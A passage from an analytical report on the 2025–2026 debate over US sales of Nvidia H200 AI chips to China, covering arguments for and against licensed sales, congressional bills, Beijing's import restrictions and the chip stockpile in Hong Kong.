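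Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, centred her opening statement on the military argument when Jensen Huang testified on 3 December. She told him she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records her saying that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips. If she meant the H200 programme, she was counting chips approved for sale rather than chips shipped.

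### How much sales would narrow the lead

McGuire calculated in December 2025 that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. The rule BIS published a month later allows fewer. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire put the cap at about a million H200s, and possibly another million of the older H100s. The H200s alone would raise the AI compute China installed in 2026 to about three and a half times what Chinese chips could supply. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated a lower cap of almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips (CNAS 2026). BIS had approved nearly that many by May.

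By McGuire's figures, three million H200s would equal about 9% of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026, while Huawei would add at most 4%. Even with both, China would gain only about an eighth as much compute as Nvidia makes in a year. McGuire's argument therefore depends more on how concentrated the chips are than on China's total. If four Chinese companies split the three million chips equally and each put its share in one place, each would have a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest then operating in the United States. Training works best with all the chips in one location, so a single site of that size could support a leading model even if China stayed far behind in total compute.

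Pottinger also rejected the idea that sales would make China give up on its own chips. He quoted Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association as saying that China imports technology "to catch up better". Pottinger reasoned that if Beijing will pay for a domestic industry anyway, Washington should let it spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in second place.

### McGuire's argument against any conditional sale

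McGuire argues that even strict conditions on sales would not work, because no policy can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". For example, he thinks the January rule would block most or all sales if BIS applied it faithfully, but would protect very little if BIS applied it loosely.

Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer. HBM is scarce and its makers cannot quickly produce more, so almost any extra chip for China takes memory that another chip could have used. An honest exporter would therefore struggle to make this certification, but the Commerce Department would also struggle to prove that one was knowingly false. The same is true of an exporter's promise that Tencent or Alibaba will keep the military away from the chips.

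He also worries about the precedent. If BIS applied the 50% formula to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2027, it could permit the sale of 2.5 million of them, which would increase the compute China installs that year more than tenfold.

McGuire's argument is strong against relying on buyers' promises about how they will use chips, but weaker against limiting the quantity sold. BIS can count chips as they leave the country, so it could enforce a cap of 50,000 a year about as well as it enforces a ban. That cap would allow some sales while doing little to help China train leading models. McGuire objects to the actual cap mostly because it is twenty times as high. His conclusion that Washington should deny China all AI chips follows only if even small sales do serious harm, but military laboratories can already get small numbers of chips without a licence.

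### Amodei's case for a larger lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the AI industry's best-known supporter of denying China advanced chips. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he called the H200 decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei has a commercial interest in the question. Khawam observes that AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would receive the chips, while chipmakers profit from selling to them.

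Amodei also makes an argument about safety that Pottinger and McGuire do not. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. On this view, a large American lead would leave time for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he argues in the essay that democracies must "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down.

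The argument works only if American companies use the lead to slow down. They could instead use it to go faster, and export law would not stop them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also asks how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may take more risks with safety.

### American buyers first

Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks also argue that, while chips are scarce, American companies should not have to wait behind Chinese ones. Their GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made exporters offer chips to American buyers first and certify that they had no backlog of American orders, according to Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips*. Opponents played down the risk of a shortage at home and warned that strict controls could drive foreign buyers to America's rivals. Congress dropped the bill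 from that year's defence act, but the January rule contains similar conditions, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the bill inspired.

This argument has attracted people who care little about Chinese military power, including advocates for American start-ups. It doesn't justify a permanent ban, because it applies only while demand exceeds supply. It also doesn't explain on its own why Chinese buyers should come last, since a chip sold to France is just as unavailable to an American start-up. Banks's bill covered only countries under an American arms embargo, and the case for singling them out also depends on the security argument.

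### A full ban, a ban on new chips and review by Congress

McGuire would ban all AI chip sales to China. Banks used similar language in June, when he said he hoped the United States would "draw a red line" and "never send" its AI chips to China. The argument about compute most directly supports a full ban, because it also applies to weaker chips such as the H20.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks and Warren now sponsor, would ban less than that. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Trump also opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the bill would mainly stop him or BIS from changing course. A ban on only the newest chips is easier to agree on but harder to defend on McGuire's reasoning. He measures computing power as the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips,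 so a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more. Without a low limit on H200s, a ban on Blackwells would raise China's costs more than it would limit its compute.

For H200-class chips, Mast's House version would leave the decision with the Commerce Department but give Congress 30 days to object to each licence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) compares this to Congress's review of foreign arms sales since 1976. A supporter of some chip sales could vote for the House version, because it settles who reviews a sale without deciding whether the sale is wise. To stop a licence, Congress would have to pass a resolution and probably override a veto. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block arms sales this way, none of which succeeded.

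### Where the argument is most open to doubt

Supporters of denial rarely say what would change their minds, but some have made testable forecasts. McGuire's are the most precise. He expects no Huawei chip to beat the H200 before the end of 2027, and Huawei's output to fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions. If Huawei did much better, his claim that China cannot make enough good chips would be wrong. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* already casts doubt on whether controls can hold back Chinese innovation in the long run. Feith replies that China built up industries such as high-speed rail, solar power and batteries without being provoked by comparable American controls. His examples support the view that Beijing wants self-reliance with or without controls, but they also show that it has achieved self-reliance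 in other industries.

McGuire also judged that China's refusal to import the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That looks weaker a year later, because Washington then offered the H200 and Beijing has mostly kept that out too. Feith acknowledged in June that some officials in Beijing may want to make Chinese companies rely on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes.

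The importance of compute is harder to test, because Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones despite the shortage. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It forecasts that American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 if Washington closes these routes, and that Chinese models will be only a few months behind if it does not. A small gap in 2028 would therefore count against Anthropic's view only if Washington had closed the routes first.

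Feith cites Chinese companies' complaints of shortages, smuggling by Chinese brokers and Beijing's objections to the policy as evidence that the controls are "biting". This is good evidence that Chinese companies want American chips, but it doesn't show how much the controls slow their progress on AI models. Anthropic suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls futile are trying to influence American policy. If Beijing's complaints and its dismissals both count in favour of the policy, its statements are not much use for judging whether the controls work.

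The claim that better models lead to military advantage has the least evidence behind it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy or logistics. Anthropic argues that a government can deploy a new model's military capabilities "in weeks, not years". If armed forces take years to adopt a new model, China could catch up before a lead of a few months mattered on the battlefield.

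## The case for selling China older chips

Supporters of licensed sales also want the United States to stay ahead in AI, but they think a complete ban would do more for Huawei than for American security. They expect China to get plenty of compute with or without Nvidia, so they would rather have Chinese developers use older American chips than domestic ones. Trump's officials saw his approval of H200 sales as a compromise, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. Trump would not allow Blackwell sales, but the officials believed that selling nothing would help Huawei sell its own chips.

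Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the fullest version of the argument in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had no settled view on chip sales but argued the other side for more than half an hour.

### How much compute China has without Nvidia

Huang began by claiming that China already has enough compute to build a dangerous model. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on a "fairly mundane" amount of ordinary hardware, which is abundant in China. He considers the chips that Chinese factories make with the older 7-nanometre process roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Older chips do less work per watt, but China has cheap electricity and empty data centres, so it can connect more of them.

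Patel objected that spare electricity is useless without enough chips, and cited estimates that China can produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. Huang answered that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips. The market research firm IDC counted far fewer. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* puts Huawei's shipments at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

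The two men also disagreed about what extra chips would do. Huang treats dangerous capability as a threshold that China has already crossed, so another shipment changes little. Patel thinks that every additional chip helps a developer train a better model or run more copies of it, and that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. He also thinks timing matters, because Anthropic built Mythos first and so could give American companies time to repair their software.

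Huang conceded that sales would give China more compute, saying "So what?", but did not estimate the harm. McGuire's estimate for the H200 cap suggests that the added compute could be large.

### What Huawei gains from a protected market

If Nvidia cannot sell in China, Chinese AI companies have to buy from someone else, and Huawei is the largest alternative. Their orders help pay for Huawei's next chip, and their engineers find faults in its chips and write software for them. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, used this argument to defend H20 sales in July 2025. Lowe (2025) reported in *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* that he called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and agreed that the United States should not sell its best. But he expected the sales to limit Huawei's share of the world market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of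 China Chip Curbs* (2025).

Huang also worries about markets outside China. Chinese companies publish many of the best models that anyone can download. If they tune those models for Huawei's chips, a buyer in Africa or Southeast Asia may get better results from Huawei hardware than from Nvidia's. He told Patel that if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

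Patel doubted this would be enough to make Huawei competitive abroad, since Nvidia's engineers could adapt an open model to their own chips, which would be made with a much more advanced process. Huang replied that chip design and software matter more than the manufacturing process. But Nvidia is strong in both, so his reply is also a reason to expect Nvidia to keep its foreign customers.

Supporters of H200 sales can still favour strict controls on chipmaking machines. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told senators in June that those controls were crucial to America's lead, according to The Korea Times. Selling H200s could reduce demand for Huawei's chips while the equipment controls limited how many it could make. But the sales would not reduce that demand if Beijing guaranteed Huawei's orders whatever Nvidia offered, as Pottinger expects.

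### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Most AI developers use it indirectly, by writing models in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each calculation to Nvidia's software libraries. Some of these libraries contain kernels, short programs that split a calculation across thousands of arithmetic units. Other libraries manage data traffic between chips.

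Developers stay with CUDA largely because other developers use it. Huang told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use and that every cloud offers them, so software written for CUDA can run almost anywhere. CUDA also has fewer bugs after years of use, so when a program fails, the developer can usually assume the fault is in their own code.

Supporters of sales hope that Chinese developers will keep writing for CUDA and that Huawei's rival system, CANN, will never attract enough of them to catch up. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on CNBC in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

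A Chinese laboratory switching from Nvidia's chips could keep much of its ordinary PyTorch code. But it would have to rewrite the kernels it had built for those chips, change how it divides a model among processors, and check that the new system gave the same results. A long training run might also fail for reasons its engineers had never seen.

Huang did not quantify this beyond "an enormous amount of time and energy", but he said Nvidia's engineers can often double the speed of an AI company's software. Patel put the performance of Huawei's 910C chip at between a third and a half of the H200's. On paper, a laboratory would need 20,000 to 30,000 of them to replace 10,000 H200s. If its untuned software got only half the possible speed out of each chip, it would need 40,000 to 60,000. That number would fall much of the way back to 20,000 to 30,000 as its engineers learned the new system.

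The largest developers can afford this work. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that AI is getting better at writing kernels because a computer can easily test whether a kernel is fast. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He compared CUDA to the x86 and Arm processor designs, which customers have found hard to leave. Patel countered that Teslas and iPhones sold well in China, but Chinese companies still built competitive cars and phones.

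CUDA probably keeps universities and small companies on Nvidia chips, because they cannot spare engineers to rewrite their software. It does less to keep companies such as Alibaba, whose models matter most to Washington, because they can write software for both Nvidia and Chinese chips.

Selling chips to China would give Washington limited leverage. It could threaten to withhold the next shipment, but chips already in China would keep working. Washington also cut off H20 sales in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers a reason to keep a second supplier.

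### From 95% of the market to "zero"

Huang often cites Nvidia's losses as evidence that the controls failed. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to nothing (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). In spring 2026 he gave much the same account and said the policy had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*).

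IDC's figures show that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell sharply but stayed well above zero. Nvidia had 55% of the market in 2025, according to Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor*. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 678,000 chips and had 34%, still ahead of Huawei's 28%. Huang may mean only the data-centre chips that Nvidia itself currently sells to China. Baptista and Pan note that IDC did not identify the products it counted or say whether they included smuggled Blackwells.

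US export controls prevented Nvidia from offering China its best chips, but they do not fully explain why the company failed to recover there once BIS began approving H200s. Nvidia first shipped H200s to China in August 2026 and even then forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). In April, Lutnick blamed Chinese officials who wanted to keep investment in their own industry (BGR, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'*). Huang acknowledged in May that Beijing would decide how far to protect its market, though he expected it to open eventually (NDTV, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Believes China Could Eventually Welcome AI Chips*).

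### Revenue for American research

Another argument for sales is that Chinese customers help pay for the next generation of American chips. Trump made a related complaint in his December 2025 statement, saying Biden's rules had made companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, which slowed innovation and hurt American workers (TRT World, *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China*).

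Revenue is one of the weakest parts of the case, at least for Nvidia. China once supplied up to 20% of its data-centre revenue. But The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia’s Blockbuster Sales Growth* reports that in May 2026 Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $81 billion, up 85%, with nothing from H200 sales to China. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that those sales could bring in $10 billion a year, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). That is about 3% of Nvidia's revenue at that quarter's rate. Huang also told Patel that Nvidia is short of GPUs, so it could probably sell much of the same capacity to other customers. The argument would be stronger if demand outside China fell.

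### Keeping the newest chips at home

Trump's statement excluded Blackwell and Rubin, and Huang says American companies should have "the best and the most and first". How much protection this gives depends on how far behind the older chips are. Huang told Patel that Blackwell was 50 times better than Hopper, a figure he had earlier given for energy efficiency. Dawn reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a Blackwell is about five times as fast as an H200 for inference but only 1.5 times as fast for training. By that estimate, a Chinese company training a model on H200s would get about two-thirds of a Blackwell's speed from each chip.

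The limit on which chips China can buy has also risen. In July 2025, Lutnick described the H20 as America's fourth-best chip, and five months later Trump approved sales of the second-best. Rhodium Group had already noted that, by the logic of the H20 decision, Washington has to offer better chips whenever Huawei improves if it wants to keep Huawei from taking the market. Trump has since suggested that China could have Blackwells once they are outdated, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп допустил продажу Китаю чипов Blackwell производства Nvidia* (2026).

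A sliding limit can preserve an American lead, but it does not permanently keep any particular capability out of China. That is acceptable to people who mainly want American companies to stay ahead, but much less reassuring to those who fear what a Chinese model as capable as Mythos could do.

### Licensed sales and an end to controls

Some of Huang's arguments would justify dropping the controls altogether. If China has already crossed the dangerous threshold, for example, there is little security reason to withhold Blackwells. But Huang told reporters in December 2025 that "we support export control", according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025), and he told Patel that nobody wanted to ship everything to China at all times. The Chinese government, by contrast, has long called the controls an abuse and wants Washington to lift them.

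The Trump administration wants to keep both the sales and the controls. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the H200 policy would stay, a week after he backed tougher chip limits, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Nvidia H200 China Sales Policy Stays* (2026).

### Commercial interests on both sides

Nvidia would profit from the policy Huang recommends. He told House investigators on 1 December that the chance to sell in China was "a big gift" and valued the market Nvidia had left at about $100 billion a year. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) also reports that Trump first asked Huang for a 50% share for the government, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. The government therefore earns money from a policy it is supposed to judge on security grounds. According to Hendrix, Warren told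 the Senate hearing that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family evidently held some too.

American AI developers have the opposite interest. Huang complained to Patel that the controls sacrificed the chip industry "all for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic. Nvidia's interests partly overlap with the developers', though, because it has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

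These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but don't settle who is right. Huang's claims in particular need checking, because by IDC's count he overstated Huawei's output, and he told senators on 3 December that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

### Whether Chinese companies will buy

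Patel thought Huang was contradicting himself by claiming both that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips because the chips were better and that the companies would do just as well without them. Huang replied that a customer without a better choice takes what is available. His position is consistent, but it leaves supporters of sales with a trade-off. The better an H200 is than the Huawei alternative, the more a sale helps Chinese AI, but if the two are close, Chinese companies have little reason to depend on Nvidia. Supporters therefore need the dependence to last longer than the gain in compute, which is doubtful for the large developers most able to switch.

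They also need Beijing to allow the purchases, and this assumption has proved the weakest. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought China was doing this because it wanted "semiconductor independence", Commersant reports. If Beijing stops a company from importing H200s, the company cannot become dependent on them, and Huawei keeps the customer.

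## Why and how Beijing limits imports of American chips

For most of 2026 the Chinese government has kept out chips that Washington was willing to license. It has explained why mainly in private instructions to companies, and reporters have learned of some of these instructions. As many governments have done, it wants to protect a young industry from a stronger foreign one until the young industry can compete. This case is unusual because the foreign supplier needs permission from Washington, China's rival, for every sale.

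### Dependence on Nvidia as a risk

Beijing limits imports of American chips to keep Chinese companies from depending on Nvidia, which is what supporters of licensed sales hope will happen. A company that builds its data centres and software around H200s needs more Nvidia chips each time it expands, and Washington could block those sales at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025. The company would then have to compete with other Chinese developers for chips from another supplier.

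Caixin Global's *Nvidia welcomes US nod to sell H200 AI chips in China* (2025) describes the H20 licences as explicit leverage in talks over tariffs and rare earths. Washington's decision to allow H20 sales again in July 2025 was therefore hardly more reassuring to a Chinese planner than its decision to stop them in April, because both made supply depend on how the talks were going.

Chinese chipmakers also need customers, as Huang argues when he warns about Huawei. All About Industries' *Bullets with frosting* describes the worry that imports would slow the development of domestic chip companies. Orders can move quickly. Caixin Global reports that revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose 4,348% in the first half of 2025, to 2.88 billion yuan ($407 million). The percentage is so high partly because Cambricon had earned only about 65 million yuan a year earlier. The period ended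 before Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20, so Washington's restrictions and the general AI boom probably contributed more to this growth than Beijing did.

If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 takes no sale away from it. Beijing's best argument for limiting imports is therefore about later years. A company that spends 2026 writing software for Nvidia's chips will be harder for Huawei to win over in 2028, and investors will hesitate to fund a new factory if the government might allow more imports before it is finished. This argument supports limiting imports, but not refusing all of them while chips are scarce.

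Wei Shaojun said that China imports technology to catch up better, a remark Pottinger quoted to Congress in January 2026. Wei was speaking for an industry group, not the government, but Beijing's later rules follow the same principle. Under those rules, Beijing treats an imported chip as useful if it trains a model that Chinese chips cannot yet train well, and as a threat if it does work that Huawei's chips could do.

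Beijing also has its own security worries. Licensed H200s pass through the United States so that Washington can collect its 25%, and Chinese officials reportedly fear that the chips could arrive with hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. There is no public evidence that anyone has tampered with one. The licence conditions are a more concrete concern because they require details about cloud companies' customers, so Washington would learn something about Chinese computing from every sale even if the hardware were safe.

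### The officials who decide

Four government bodies carry out most of Beijing's limits on American chip imports. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, has to approve each H200 purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the electronics industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, handles data and network security. Customs officers enforce the limits at the border.

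These bodies seldom publish their decisions on Nvidia's chips. Instead, an official calls in a company, or a customs office tells customs brokers that a product cannot enter. This lets Beijing loosen or tighten its policy within days and treat ByteDance differently from a state-owned bank. It also lets the government avoid announcing an import ban while it demands that Washington lift an export ban.

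Companies have to plan around import instructions they cannot look up. In January, Nvidia protected itself by asking Chinese customers to pay for H200s in full upfront, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*. If customs then turned the chips away, the buyers would already have paid. Secrecy also makes the policy hard to study, because most published figures on Chinese import approvals come from unnamed people and several conflict.

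### The H20 in 2025

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track it or shut it down. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals to require location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

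Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. Pride may have played a part, as the Financial Times reported that senior officials were insulted by Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In September the internet regulator also told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card Nvidia made for China.

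Beijing's limits severely reduced sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the H20 brought in only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, less than 0.1% of the company's revenue. TrendForce reports that she blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition for the lack of large orders.

Beijing gave up fairly little by turning down the H20. According to The Straits Times' *China gives green light to importing first batch of Nvidia’s H200*, Huawei and other Chinese companies had products that could rival the H20 but still lagged far behind the H200. Trump's announcement in December 2025 therefore gave Chinese officials a harder choice.

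### Emergency meetings and a domestic quota

Chinese officials held emergency meetings that month to decide whether to allow H200 imports, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis (2025). Chinese technology companies had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, when Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

One proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each H200. Tying each import to a sale for Huawei or Cambricon could settle the conflict between China's AI developers and its chipmakers, but it would increase the chipmakers' sales only if they had chips left to sell. If they were already selling everything they made, the quota would mostly affect which customers got them.

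The Daily Star's *Nvidia seeks full upfront payment for H200 chips in China* reports that in January officials asked some companies to pause their H200 orders while regulators worked out the ratio. Customs told its agents that H200s could not enter the country. Officials also told technology companies not to buy the chip unless they had to, and discussed exemptions for research and development and for work with universities, according to TradingPedia (2026).

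Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to demand full upfront payment for H200 GPUs from China customers* predicted that Beijing would keep barring the military, sensitive government bodies, operators of critical infrastructure and state-owned companies from buying the chip, on security grounds. So both governments wanted to keep the H200 away from the Chinese military, Washington because it feared how the military would use the chip and Beijing because it feared the chip might compromise the military's security. Northwestern Polytechnical University's contracts for H200 servers that same month suggest that neither government fully controlled who could get the chip.

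### Approvals that produced almost no deliveries

Beijing appeared to relent at the end of January, during a visit by Huang, when it approved the import of several hundred thousand H200s. Most were for three large internet companies, while other buyers queued for later batches. Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026) names the three as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent and gives the total as more than 400,000.

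The chips did not arrive. Washington was the obstacle at first, because BIS had apparently approved no sales by February. New reports emerged in March that Beijing had approved imports. Nvidia restarted production of the H200, and Huang announced orders from "many customers in China", according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026).

By May the positions had reversed. Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Engadget reports that they pulled back after receiving guidance from Beijing. A change on the American side apparently prompted the guidance, but it is unclear what changed. The licence conditions are an obvious candidate, because Chinese buyers had already asked for edits to a draft of them.

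Kessler testified in mid-July that very few H200s had been shipped to China, including Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Two rounds of reported Chinese approvals had led to almost no deliveries in six months, which is a good reason to treat any later report of an approval with caution.

### The July limit and the first deliveries

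A narrower policy emerged that month. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than half the number it had reportedly approved in January. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Each buyer also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs.

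The split between training and inference makes sense because the two work differently. A large training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, and a fault in the hardware or its software can waste much of that time. A company can divide inference among many separate groups of chips and move it to Huawei's hardware one service at a time. Inference is also likely to provide the steady, growing orders that a young chipmaker needs.

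Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) called the policy a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the training bottleneck while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, thought Beijing might allow imports because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon. Neither view came from the government, but both fit the terms it set.

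ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the following weeks, the Financial Times reported in August. The newspaper said Washington allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those chips kept off the mainland, as *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also reports. Chinese officials directed the companies to ship their orders to Hong Kong instead, although the companies had no data centres there, according to *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026).

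### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China but runs its own customs. US export rules have treated it as China since 2020, so a licensed H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse already counts as exported to China, even though Beijing has not yet let it into the mainland.

In early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One of them said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months. Small numbers had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

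Companies could not easily run that many chips in Hong Kong. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts at full power, before counting cooling and the rest of each server. On the mainland, they would add a lot of computing power. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of 2026, and Patel estimates that an H200 is two to three times as powerful as Huawei's 910C. If most of those shipments were 910C-class chips, the stockpile would hold more computing power than Huawei supplies in a year at that rate.

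Leaving the chips in Hong Kong has been expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* converts that to $900,000, or about $112,500 per chip. That figure includes the rest of the server, so it isn't directly comparable with Nvidia's $27,000 price. But Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $61,500 each for two H200s in October, which also suggests a large premium for chips already inside the country.

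### Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales

On an earnings call on 17 November, Kress, by then also interim chief executive, announced the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales for the quarter to 25 October. Nvidia had assumed no such sales in its forecast. They made up only about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter.

The revenue gives a rough check on the number of chips. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s. The number would be lower if Nvidia charged more, for example by selling some chips in larger systems. The price rise that Reuters reported implies that complete servers cost about $37,500 per chip a year ago, and at that price $2.4 billion buys 64,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cautions that the Hopper family includes other chips and that Nvidia gave no figure for the H200 alone.

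| Count | Chips | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies | More than 2 million | December 2025 |
| Approved for import by Beijing | More than 400,000 | January 2026 |
| Licensed by Washington, including AMD chips | 879,868 | To 11 May 2026 |
| Beijing's reported limit | Fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
| Implied by Nvidia's licensed sales | About 64,000 to 89,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
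| Reported in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November 2026 |
| Admitted to the mainland | About 10,000 each for several companies | By early November 2026 |

If between six and nine companies received 10,000 chips each, the deliveries would account for all the revenue. If only four did, between 24,000 and 49,000 of the chips sold might be held in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold fewer chips than Washington licensed because a licence does not oblige anyone to buy and Beijing was telling companies to hold back.

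The stockpile of 600,000 H200s is much harder to explain. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost $16.2 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Earlier sales add little, since H200s made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Sales over the two quarters total at most $3.3 billion, enough for about 122,000 chips. Even if all of those had stopped in Hong Kong, licensed sales would not account for the other 478,000 or so.

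Nvidia may still own the missing chips. A company normally records a sale when the customer takes control of the goods, so chips waiting for Beijing's permission could remain in Nvidia's inventory. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, very close to the number missing.

But that explanation makes the chips' location puzzling. To reach Hong Kong legally, the chips would have needed export licences and would have had to pass through the United States, where Nvidia or its customers would have paid the 25% tariff. The tariff on 600,000 chips would come to about $4 billion, a large sum to pay on stock that Nvidia had not sold and Beijing might refuse. Nearly all of the chips would also have had to arrive after mid-July, because Kessler testified then that very few had reached Hong Kong or the mainland.

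Traders outside the licensing programme may instead have brought some of the chips to Hong Kong, in which case Nvidia would not have counted them as licensed sales to China. But traders are unlikely to have moved hundreds of thousands of chips this way and then left them in warehouses when mainland prices had tripled. More likely, most of the 600,000 are Nvidia's unsold stock, and Reuters' sources counted chips set aside for Chinese buyers elsewhere as well as those in Hong Kong. US customs receipts could help settle this, since a $4 billion tariff payment should be easy to find.

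### Nvidia's decision to stop shipping

On the same earnings call, Kress confirmed that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), did not say whether the halt was permanent.

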